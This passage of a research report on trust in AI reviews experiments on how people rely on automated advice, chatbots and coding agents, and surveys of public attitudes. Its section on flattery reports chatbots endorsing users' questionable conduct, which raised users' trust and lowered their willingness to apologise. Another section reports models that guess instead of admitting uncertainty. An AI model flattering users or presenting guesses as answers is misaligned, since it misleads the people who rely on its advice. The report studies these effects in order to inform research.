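The ratios are also based on few cases. Ana's and Ben's RSRs each use 12, so one different decision would change either RSR by 8 percentage points, and chance could easily explain the gap between them. As AI improves, the cases in which only the person is right become rarer, so researchers need more cases overall to measure whether people can still catch its mistakes.

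*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral advice may have no right answer to score it against. For example, no test can show whether a chatbot was right to advise someone to leave a job. An AI agent that works for hours on a piece of software poses a different problem, because few people would write the software themselves first so that a researcher could compare the two versions.

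### Whose goals and whose errors

The ratios count every error equally. Suppose that each time Ana or Ben wrongly accepted the scanner's advice, the doctor had suspected a melanoma that the scanner classified as harmless, and each time they wrongly rejected it, they ordered an unnecessary biopsy. Ana would then miss six melanomas and order five unnecessary biopsies, while Ben would miss nine and order two. Most patients would choose Ana, although both doctors score 81. Researchers could give missed cancers more weight, but a patient might choose different weights from a clinic that pays for biopsies.

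Lee and See define trust in terms of the goals of whoever depends on the system. In CK's case, that was the phone operator that bought Dun & Bradstreet's ratings. If the operator had known exactly how often the ratings were wrong, its trust would have been perfectly calibrated. It could still have refused CK a contract, because losing a customer who paid €10 a month would have cost it little.

CK could not have corrected this by adjusting her own trust. Knowles, Richards and Kroeger (2022), in *The Many Facets of Trust in AI*, found that the literature they reviewed dealt mainly with people who knowingly use AI, not with people like her who are subject to it. Misuse and disuse are mistakes only a user can make. Parasuraman and Riley's idea of abuse did cover designers and managers, but it concerned how their decisions affected the people operating the machine.

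Knowles and colleagues also separate the question of whether a technology works as intended from whether anyone should use it for that purpose. Lee and See's "purpose" does not answer the second question, because it concerns whether people use automation as its designers intended, and designers may intend something bad. A manager might buy a program that predicts which employees will try to form a union, check its predictions carefully, and follow it only when it is right. Both of the manager's ratios would be 1, but the employees would be worse off than if the manager had trusted the program less.

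## What experiments on trust calibration have found

Researchers who study trust calibration usually change one thing, such as whether people see a system's mistakes, and measure the effect on people's trust or reliance. Before 2025 they mostly tested simple aids, such as a statistical formula or a program that classified cases. Newer experiments use chatbots and AI agents, whose errors are often harder to spot.

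### After people see a machine make mistakes

For *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Mary Dzindolet and colleagues asked students at Cameron University to look at slides of terrain and say whether each showed a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave its own answer. The students at first considered the aid reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. But the explanation also increased trust in aids that did not deserve it, so it did not improve the students' calibration.

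In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied the same reaction in five experiments with 2,367 people. In the first, 361 people played a university admissions officer and predicted how well real MBA students had done. Some made 15 practice predictions, some watched a statistical model make them, some did both, and a control group did neither. The first three groups saw the right answer after each prediction. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus, which paid $1 for each of ten predictions within five percentiles of the truth.

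The model was more accurate than people in all five experiments, but those who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat them. Dietvorst and colleagues call this algorithm aversion and think people lose confidence in a machine faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. For people who had seen both records, rejecting the model was clearly an error. Those who had seen only the model's mistakes are harder to blame, because they had no record of their own to compare it with.

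Other researchers have often cited this paper as proof that people generally dislike algorithms, although most people in its control groups chose the model, as Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation*. In one of their own experiments, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice, and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. Some people read that it came from an algorithm, others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. On average, those who thought it came from an algorithm moved 45 per cent of the way towards it, compared with 30 per cent for the others. At those rates, someone who first guessed 143 pounds would have moved up by nine pounds instead of six.

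Logg and colleagues also asked researchers to predict the result of a similar experiment, and the researchers predicted the opposite. The preference for the algorithm weakened when people chose between it and their own judgement, as they had in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues. Professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

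People who know nothing about a system's record tend to accept its advice, and many stop relying on it after watching it fail. But some keep following it. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide people to a meeting room, then filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. The robot pointed towards an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building. All 26 participants followed it, although half had just seen it lose its way. They had little time to think, and some may have doubted that a university would put them in danger, so the result may overstate how readily people would follow a robot in a real fire.

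Later work suggests that people's stated trust in a system can change more after an error than their reliance on it does. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies of trust in AI advice. Only one, by Klingbeil and colleagues in 2024, deliberately exposed people to AI errors. Participants' stated trust fell modestly, their reliance fell less, and they still relied on the AI too much. One experiment is thin evidence for a general rule, but it is a reason for caution about studies that measure only stated trust after a system fails.

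### Confidence scores and explanations

A system could help its users by showing which of its answers are doubtful. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested this in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*. They asked 72 people recruited online to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, using facts such as age and occupation. When people could see the AI's confidence in each prediction, they followed it more often when its confidence was high, which is what good calibration requires. But their own predictions became no more accurate. Cases that were hard for the AI were generally hard for people too, so knowing that the AI might be wrong did not help them find the right answer.

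Zhang and colleagues also showed a small group which facts had influenced each prediction, and found no sign that this improved calibration. Bansal and colleagues (2021) tested explanations on a larger scale in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* People judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test, with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The advice often helped, but explanations did not improve results further, because they made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

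Wischnewski and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people who could see more of a model's workings were worse at detecting and correcting its mistakes. They may have had too much information to take in.

In a more recent review of 35 studies with 19,774 participants, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) also concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable but often fail to improve decisions or reduce overreliance. Highly technical explanations can reinforce misplaced trust, and so can very simple ones, especially among inexperienced professionals who know little about AI. Romeo and Conti looked only for studies of overreliance and related biases, so their review provides much less evidence on whether explanations help people who reject good advice.

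An explanation is useful if it gives people something they can check. For example, a skin scanner that highlights surgical ink around a mole gives the doctor a good reason to doubt its result. A paragraph of plausible medical reasoning may only make the result sound more convincing.

### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried to make people examine an AI's advice before accepting it. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace whichever ingredient had the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested replacements and was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to decide before they saw its suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked.

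These obstacles reduced overreliance compared with showing only the suggestion and an explanation, though they did not eliminate it. They helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than they helped other people. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. A company that chose the design its customers preferred would therefore tend to choose one that made them rely on the AI too much.

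Romeo and Conti's review supports the general approach, since they found that people who put more effort into checking were less likely to accept bad recommendations. But this effort takes time, and a doctor who had to write down a diagnosis before seeing every scan result might reasonably question whether the scanner saves time.

### When adding a person makes things worse

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people working alone. But together they did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by an average of nearly a quarter of a standard deviation (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

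People who were more accurate than the AI tended to do better still when they worked with it. When the AI was more accurate, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone, presumably because people overruled it at the wrong times. The losses from combining the two were clearest on decisions, and there were signs of a gain on tasks such as writing.

The experiments in the meta-analysis are dated, because almost all of them tested systems weaker than those of 2026. As AI improves, there will be more decisions in which a person's corrections do harm on average. Someone must still hear complaints and take responsibility for decisions, but an organisation should check whether its human reviewers catch errors before telling the public that they do.

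### What chatbot users can tell from an answer

Chatbots explain nearly everything they write, so their users almost always face the problem that Bansal and colleagues found with explanations. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can judge a chatbot's answer from its wording. Their 301 American participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The questions came from a test of academic and professional knowledge or from a trivia quiz.

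Steyvers and colleagues measured a language model's confidence by the probabilities it assigned to its possible answers, which users normally never see. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model's confidence was higher for the right one about 75 to 78 per cent of the time. People's estimates of the chance that an answer was correct were higher for the right one only about 59 or 60 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. The probabilities thus contained useful information about which answers to trust, but very little of it reached users.

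Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-3.5, one of the models, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a typical short one had 34. Readers may well take length as a sign of knowledge, which is reasonable with a human expert, since a person who knew little would run out of things to say.

Wording also had a strong effect. People gave lower estimates when an explanation began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am sure". To simulate a chatbot that conveys its confidence more accurately, Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings in which the wording matched the model's real confidence. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

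However, as in the income experiment by Zhang and colleagues, participants' own answers did not improve. Those in the academic test lacked the knowledge to do better than the model. They chose its answer 82 per cent of the time, and when they chose a different one, they were right in 33 per cent of cases while the model was right in 39 per cent. Outside the laboratory, someone who reads "I am not sure" can look the answer up or ask a colleague, so expressions of uncertainty are probably more useful there than they were in this experiment.

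The experiment may overstate how much people overestimate chatbots. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50 to 63 per cent of the time. People who expected a chatbot's usual performance would have been too optimistic. Newer models have also replaced all the ones in the study. But a more accurate chatbot's errors are not necessarily easier to recognise, because they may be just as fluent as its correct answers.

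Even a chatbot that reported its confidence honestly would sometimes mislead people, because its confidence only roughly separates right answers from wrong ones. In one scenario in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), cutting a model's error rate from 25 to 5 per cent by withholding doubtful answers means discarding more than half of its correct ones. On 100 questions, the model would give fewer than 38 right answers instead of 75. Many users would find such a model useless and go back to one that guesses when unsure.

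### How often leading models guess

AI companies make very different choices about this trade-off. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions in its AA-Omniscience test and counts how often they guess wrongly instead of admitting they do not know. The figures below come from the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). "Effort" is a setting for how much computation a model uses on an answer.

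| Model | Company | Month of the figure | Guesses, as a share of the questions it could not answer correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | OpenAI | November 2026 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | Anthropic | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | Google | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October 2026 | 4% |

These percentages measure how often a model guesses when it cannot answer correctly, not the share of all its answers that are wrong. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, a model that guesses 59 per cent of the time gives about 24 wrong answers and declines to answer 16 times, while one that guesses 4 per cent of the time gives about two wrong answers and declines 38 times. When the first model gives an answer, it is right about 71 per cent of the time, compared with about 97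 per cent for the second. A user should therefore believe the second model's answers far more readily, even though both models can answer the same number of questions correctly.

A user who has learned from one chatbot that a definite answer is nearly always right could therefore be badly misled by another. Conversely, someone used to frequent guesses may waste time checking a model that rarely makes them. A low guessing rate doesn't guarantee a good model, because one that refused every question would score zero. The figures show that users receive signals of very different quality, but they don't measure whether users notice.

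### Flattery and trust

A chatbot can also win trust by agreeing with its user, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how common it is by giving 11 models requests for personal advice and descriptions of questionable behaviour. The models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. Some of the cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of the cases where the forum had judged the writer at fault.

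Cheng and colleagues tested the effects of flattering chatbots in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot instructed either to endorse their behaviour or to disapprove of it. Compared with people who talked to the disapproving version, those who talked to the flattering one rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

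Participants also trusted the AI more when it told them they were right. They rated its competence 8 per cent higher and its moral qualities, such as honesty and goodwill, 9 per cent higher, and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. These differences are modest and followed a single conversation, but they mean that part of people's trust came from hearing that they were right, which is a poor guide to whether the advice was good.

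Some participants may have distrusted the unflattering chatbot because it scolded them, which weakens the comparison. The study's preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), gives the chatbot's instructions, which were to treat the person's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The scolding was perhaps unfair, since nobody had established who was at fault in the participants' real quarrels. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and they found that people tended to read neutral replies as agreement.

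In another of the experiments, 801 people read advice about an invented quarrel. Half believed a person had written it, and half believed an AI had. Those who believed it came from an AI said they trusted it less, but flattery changed their view of the quarrel just as much. Measuring only stated trust would have made them seem more guarded than they were.

*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result from a study in several cultures, in which people reported trusting AI less than humans for moral advice but changed their judgements about as much in response to either. A warning label that lowers people's stated trust in a chatbot may therefore do little to protect them from its influence. People can also say they trust a system but not use it.

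### Supervising an agent

AI agents give people less to judge than chatbots do, because they return finished work after many steps that the user did not watch. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people check such work. In the study, 36 people who could program in Python completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, the code broke a requirement but still passed the checks, which participants knew covered only basic functions.

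Participants found and fixed the hidden error in 28 of 71 tasks (39 per cent). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it (79 per cent), they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. After the first three tasks, everyone saw how their code had performed. They then fixed the hidden error in 18 of 35 tasks, up from 10 of 36, but when they missed one they were about as confident as before.

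An obvious failure seems to have made people more careful only briefly. When a hidden error came directly after a task in which the checks had failed, participants caught it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they caught it in 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. A brief effect would fit what one user told Dissanayake and colleagues in an earlier interview, that a made-up reference from an AI "snapped me out of it". In *Algorithm Aversion*, seeing errors put people off the algorithm altogether, but participants here could not stop using the agent.

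Better programmers caught more errors, from 17 per cent among beginners to 57 per cent among advanced programmers, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. People who caught an error had spent nearly twice as long on the task (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8) as those who missed one, and had spent more of that time without typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A manager who monitors clicks and keystrokes to see whether staff are supervising an agent could easily mistake careful checking for inactivity.

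The agent made an error in four of the six tasks, a higher rate than in normal work. With a more reliable agent, people would encounter fewer errors but would probably also check less carefully. The tasks were also far shorter than the day-long jobs that agents now do, and a reviewer would struggle to read a day's worth of code in ten minutes.

Interviews suggest that working developers rely on assumptions about an agent's work. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), experienced developers assume that an agent will follow its plan, and that code is correct if it passes its tests. Anyone who made the second assumption would have missed the hidden errors in the experiment. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers also trust agents more in areas they do not know. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known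 a month earlier, and said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works".

Another developer gave the same request to two agents and felt safer when their reports agreed. Agreement is a reasonable check if the agents make different mistakes, but a much weaker one if they learned from similar data and may make the same ones. None of these shortcuts is foolish for someone with a deadline, but they lead people to do the least checking on the subjects they know least about.

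### Mammograms in Sweden

In a large Swedish trial, the organisers largely decided how far radiologists would rely on AI, instead of leaving this to each radiologist. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden's breast cancer screening. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images, and radiologists decided which women to call back.

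Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported the main results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Among about 106,000 randomly assigned women, screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Earlier results showed that AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent, according to a January 2026 report by the cancer news service ecancer.

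This is much stronger evidence than a laboratory experiment, because the patients and the cancers were real. It also shows that Vaccaro and colleagues' average need not hold when an organisation plans who reads what. But the trial did not measure trust, and because it compared two whole ways of working, it can't show how much of the benefit came from accurate software, from extra attention to risky images, or from radiologists who knew when to overrule the AI. A hospital that bought the same software and let its staff use it as they liked might get a different result.

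The organisers could also tell whether the software was missing cancers, because they followed everyone in the trial and counted the cancers found after a clear result. An individual radiologist who clears a mammogram may never learn that the woman found a lump a year later.

### People who never see the record

Participants in most of these experiments were more attentive than the public usually is. They had agreed to take part, usually for money or course credit, and knew that their job was to judge the system. Among the laboratory studies that Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed, 29 explicitly recruited students and eight recruited experts. Only two of the 96 papers they reviewed concerned medicine.

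The experiments on errors also gave people unusually good feedback. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' study learned the right answer to 15 predictions within 20 minutes, whereas the patient with the missed melanoma learned of one error after a year. If people do become averse to algorithms after seeing them fail, the public may react mostly to a failure in the news, which is weak evidence of how often a system fails. No experiment here tested whether the public reacts this way.

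Some findings probably apply to the public better than others. Participants in Logg and colleagues' experiment gave an algorithm's advice extra weight despite knowing nothing about its record, and chatbot users were swayed by long answers and flattery. People who have no record to judge by may rely on such cues even more than participants did. But the participants had little to lose, and someone facing an operation might question the advice more closely.

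Telling people what a system can and cannot do may make them safer without making them less trusting. Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment by Khastgir and colleagues in which people learned about the capabilities and limits of an automated vehicle before using it. Their trust rose whether the vehicle was highly capable or not, but they had fewer accidents with the less capable one. But somebody has to test the vehicle first, and as Knowles and Richards argued, the public cannot do that for each system it meets.

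Participants in every experiment here could accept, reject or correct a system's output, which CK could not do with her credit score. For her, the closest equivalent to well-calibrated trust would be contesting wrong decisions and accepting correct ones. Researchers could test this by giving people a mix of correct and incorrect decisions about themselves, with different kinds of explanation, and recording which ones they appeal.

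## What surveys show about public trust in AI and its makers

Opinion polls reach people whom laboratory experiments leave out, including those who have never knowingly used an AI system. In recent American polls, more people expect harm than good from AI, and only a minority trust it or the companies behind it, although more people use it each year. Researchers have also used surveys to test whether people who trust their institutions also trust AI.

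### What the questions measure

Someone can worry about AI, find a chatbot's answers reliable, distrust the company that made it, and still expect the government to keep that company in check. Pollsters need a separate question for each attitude. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), for example, measures trust in AI companies separately from trust in government, and uses three questions about the government's competence to regulate AI to measure trust in government.

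In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and criticize researchers for often using "perception", "attitude", "acceptance" and "trust" interchangeably. The word "trust" appeared more than 100 times per study on average, though only about a tenth of the studies were specifically about trust.

A poll of 1,397 Americans in March 2026 shows why the difference between concern and distrust matters. According to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 25 per cent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time, compared with 12 per cent of those who said they knew hardly anything. But the first group was also more likely to be very concerned about AI, by 50 per cent to 31. A researcher who treated concern as a measure of distrust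 would wrongly conclude that the first group trusted AI less.

Most polls also ask about "AI" without saying which kind, and respondents may think only of systems they have noticed. In the Quinnipiac poll, 17 per cent said AI did not affect their daily lives at all, an answer CK might also have given the day before the phone operator turned her down.

### More Americans expect harm than good

In November 2026, Max Roser, founder of the research website Our World in Data, compared five American surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026). He included only surveys that selected people at random, because polls that anyone can sign up for can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when the Pew Research Center put the same question to a random sample, 3 per cent did.

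| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Adults surveyed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | 19–23 March | 1,397 | 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 34% more good than harm |
| Gallup and Bentley University | 4–11 May | 3,270 | 39% thought AI does more harm than good, 9% more good than harm, 52% equal amounts |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 | More negative answers than positive ones |
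| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June | 3,488 | 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% more excited than concerned, 37% equally both |
| Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 | More negative answers than positive ones; 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society, 2% "extremely good" |

The size of the gap depends heavily on the wording. Gallup offered a middle answer, which half the respondents chose, while Quinnipiac made people choose between harm and good. Pew asked people to weigh excitement against concern, and only 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac asked about the two feelings separately and found that 35 per cent were at least somewhat excited and 80 per cent at least somewhat concerned, so at least 15 per cent were both.

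Opinion has become more negative. In 2021, 37 per cent of Pew's respondents were more concerned than excited (Euronews, 2026). Pew worded the question slightly differently then, which may explain part of the change. But Quinnipiac also found that the share expecting more harm rose from 44 per cent in April 2025 to 55 per cent within a year.

None of these five results measures trust. A lorry driver may expect AI to do more harm than good because she thinks it will take her job, which is more likely the better AI works. Roser also mentions a September 2026 poll in which 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that AI "could potentially threaten human survival", and infers that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That may be true, but it is easy to agree that something "could potentially" happen, and someone who is somewhat concerned may think the risk very small.

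### Whom Americans trust

People's answers about trust depend on what or whom pollsters ask about. In the Quinnipiac poll, 21 per cent thought they could trust information from AI most or almost all of the time, 49 per cent only some of the time, and 27 per cent hardly ever.

Gallup and Bentley University asked how much people trust businesses to use AI responsibly. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27 per cent of respondents trusted them "a lot" or "some", down from 31 per cent in 2025 but above the levels of 2023 and 2024. This question comes closest to CK's situation, because "businesses" includes both the firm that produces credit scores and the phone operator that buys them.

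In a Pew survey of 1,754 American adults conducted from 16 to 23 November, 33 per cent had confidence in the leaders of technology companies to act in the public's best interests (Ludwig, 2026, *Key finding*). *One in three Americans has confidence in tech company leaders, Pew finds* (2026) reports that only 4 per cent had a great deal of confidence and 22 per cent had none at all. Confidence was higher in journalists (52 per cent) and the military (75 per cent). Elected officials had about the same rating as the technology leaders (32 per cent), so they are poorly placed to vouch for AI companies.

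YouGov asked Americans on 13 November how trustworthy, in general, they rated the leaders of major AI companies (*How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders*, 2026). This question is about character, whereas Gallup's is about conduct in one area. A person could think an executive dishonest and still expect the company to use AI responsibly for fear of lawsuits.

A poll by CNBC and Generation Lab asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 which of nine executives they trusted "to act responsibly on AI". Wilkins (2026), in *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*, reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella was the most trusted, at 35 per cent. Sixty-nine per cent did not trust Sam Altman of OpenAI, and 81 per cent did not trust Alex Karp of Palantir, which sells software to armies and police forces. Some respondents may have chosen "don't trust" for executives they hardly knew.

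Young adults seem to view AI differently from its makers. In the Quinnipiac poll, 26 per cent of those born between 1997 and 2008 trusted AI's information most or almost all of the time, compared with 15 per cent of baby boomers. Yet Gallup found that adults under 30 were less likely than Americans as a whole to trust businesses to use AI responsibly. The share of under-30s who did fell from 30 to 20 per cent in a year, and 41 per cent had no trust at all. The two polls used different questions and age groups, but the pattern fits the distinction Duenser and Douglas drew between relying on a technology and trusting whoever supplies it.

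Americans are not very confident in the regulators either. In a Pew survey of 25 countries published in October 2025, 44 per cent of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 89 per cent of Indians. In March 2026, 74 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. People can hold that view because they distrust AI, or because they trust the government to do more.

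These figures show that AI companies have not convinced most Americans that they deserve trust. The figures don't measure whether the companies do deserve it. In Onora O'Neill's view, low trust is a problem only if the companies are more trustworthy than the public thinks.

### Why use can rise while trust stays low

The share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37 per cent in April 2025 to 51 per cent in March 2026, but trust in its information hardly changed. Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, called the contradiction between use and trust "striking". Since 51 per cent of adults had used AI for research and only 21 per cent trusted its information most of the time, at least 30 per cent must have used it without trusting it that much.

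People can use AI often without trusting it much. Someone who trusts a chatbot "only some of the time" may use it to find sources and then read them, which is a sensible way to use a tool that often guesses. The stakes also vary by task, and a person who would never let AI manage their savings can still ask it for a recipe every day. When YouGov polled 1,287 Americans in December 2025, only 10 per cent said they would trust AI with every task. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that half the public uses AI every week despite concerns about privacy and trust.

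Kreps, George and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the artificial intelligence "Trust paradox"*, looked for other reasons why people support AI more than they trust it. In October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, they showed 1,008 Americans descriptions of AI in cars, armed drones, surgery, police surveillance and the moderation of social media. They asked separately whether people supported each use and whether they trusted it. Support was higher than trust, especially for police surveillance. Kreps and colleagues attribute the gap to a fear of missing out, a hope that later versions will be more trustworthy, and a belief that AI saves effort and does more good than harm.

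These reasons make sense for a driver choosing a car, but less so for police surveillance, which members of the public do not use themselves. Some people may support surveillance they distrust because they expect the police to watch others, who would bear the risk.

### Comparing countries

The largest study of trust in AI comes from the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, which sells advice on AI. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. Of those surveyed, 66 per cent used AI regularly, but only 46 per cent were willing to trust it. Trust was higher in emerging economies (57 per cent) than in advanced ones (39 per cent).

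Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), an annual collection of data on AI, compares countries' trust in AI with their deliberate use of it at work. India and Nigeria rank highest on both measures, while Germany, the Czech Republic and Slovakia rank low. Trust may lead people to use AI, or they may come to trust it by using it. The samples may also affect the results, because online surveys in poorer countries tend to reach people who are younger, richer and more urban than the population as a whole.

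Rankings of countries by trust in AI can partly reflect how people answer surveys. In the AI Index, Japanese people are consistently among the least likely to agree with statements about AI. These statements cover nervousness as well as excitement and trust, so the low figures may partly reflect a reluctance to agree with any strong statement. When other researchers asked people in Japan and Britain to rate their trust in AI from 1 to 7, the average was higher in Japan (3.41) than in Britain (2.48).

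### Testing whether trust carries over

People who cannot judge an AI system may judge the institution behind it instead. Researchers call this trust transfer. *From institutional trust to AI adoption* describes how it might work for public services in China. Citizens who think the government is competent and well-meaning would expect the same of an AI service that the government presents as its own, and the effect should be stronger when the connection is more obvious. Knowles and Richards make a similar assumption when they argue that people will trust AI if they trust the rules and overseers that govern it.

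For *Beyond the machine*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026) surveyed 2,195 people in Japan and 1,040 in Britain through online panels in November 2024. In both countries, people who trusted their government, university scientists or other people in general also tended to trust AI, even after the researchers controlled for age, education, politics, fear of AI and optimism about it.

The connection between trust in government and trust in AI was fairly weak. With those other factors held constant, a person who rated the government one point higher rated AI about 0.14 points higher in Japan and 0.10 in Britain. Someone who trusted the government completely would therefore rate AI less than one point higher than someone with no trust in the government. Trust in scientists was more strongly connected to trust in AI in Japan (0.25 points) but not in Britain (0.10).

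The British trusted scientists and other people more than the Japanese did but trusted AI much less, so the pattern within each country does not hold between the two countries. Part of the connection within each country could also come from how people answer surveys, since someone who tends to pick high numbers will do so for both the government and AI.

*Trust in artificial intelligence and AI-assisted social and civic decision-making* reports a similar result among young people in Egypt, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, where confidence in institutions was among the strongest correlates of trust in AI. The state leads the introduction of AI in many Arab countries, so trusting AI there may be almost the same as trusting the government. The paper warns that people who trust AI because they trust the state may not question the state's use of it.

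### People who welcome AI because they distrust institutions

*Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) covers a wider range of countries. It uses provisional data on 40,960 people in 24 countries from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of people's beliefs. The survey asked whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Of the 33,803 people who chose one or the other, 57 per cent said good. Another 4,730 had never heard of AI. This question does not measure trust, but the survey also asked about confidence in many institutions, so the data allow an indirect test of trust transfer.

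Flanders and Nungsari trained a statistical model to predict people's views of AI from their other answers. When given one person who thought AI was good and one who thought it was bad, the model correctly identified which was which about 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The best predictor was a belief that science and technology make the world better. In every country, this belief ranked among the ten strongest predictors in at least some runs of the model. Confidence in institutions was not as consistent a predictor. After the other answers were taken into account, having more confidence in the government than others in the same country could even shift the model's prediction towards a negative view of AI.

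Flanders and Nungsari also sorted people into 11 groups by values and social position, without using their answers about AI. The group most favourable to AI, at 62 per cent, consisted of secular people with liberal views on private life and relatively little confidence in institutions. A group they call "institution-trusting civic joiners" was slightly below average, at 56 per cent. If trust in institutions simply carried over to AI, the order would be the opposite. But the groups also differed in religion, wealth and much else, and group membership explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in views of AI.

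A further analysis compared people within the same country, holding their other values constant. In two of three sets of countries, which together included 20 of the 24, those who thought their institutions competent and honest were more favourable to AI. This gives trust transfer some support, though it is one influence among several and depends on the place and on which institution people are asked about.

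Flanders and Nungsari suggest that people may come to view AI favorably by two routes. On the stewardship route, people welcome AI because they trust institutions to manage it. On the substitution route, they welcome it because they distrust institutions and hope a machine will do better. For example, a shopkeeper who has to bribe an official for every permit may prefer a program that cannot ask for money. Similarly, Maria Molina and Shyam Sundar found in 2024 that people who distrusted other humans put more trust in AI to moderate online content.

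The World Values Survey had no question on whether people wanted AI to replace any institution, so it cannot show how many favour AI because they hope it will replace institutions they distrust. If many do, a favourable poll may be a sign that a country's courts or civil service are failing. Their hope could also be misplaced, since the officials they distrust would probably choose the program and decide who can appeal against its decisions.

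### Would better institutions raise trust?

Even a strong correlation between trust in government and trust in AI would not show that improving the government raises trust in AI. Some people may trust both because they are more trusting in general. Good experiences with a public chatbot could also raise trust in the government that runs it. These surveys measure what people think of their institutions, which may have little to do with how good the institutions are. Pickering and colleagues accept that their study cannot establish causes. Experiments could, but only 12.4 per cent of the studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed used survey experiments.

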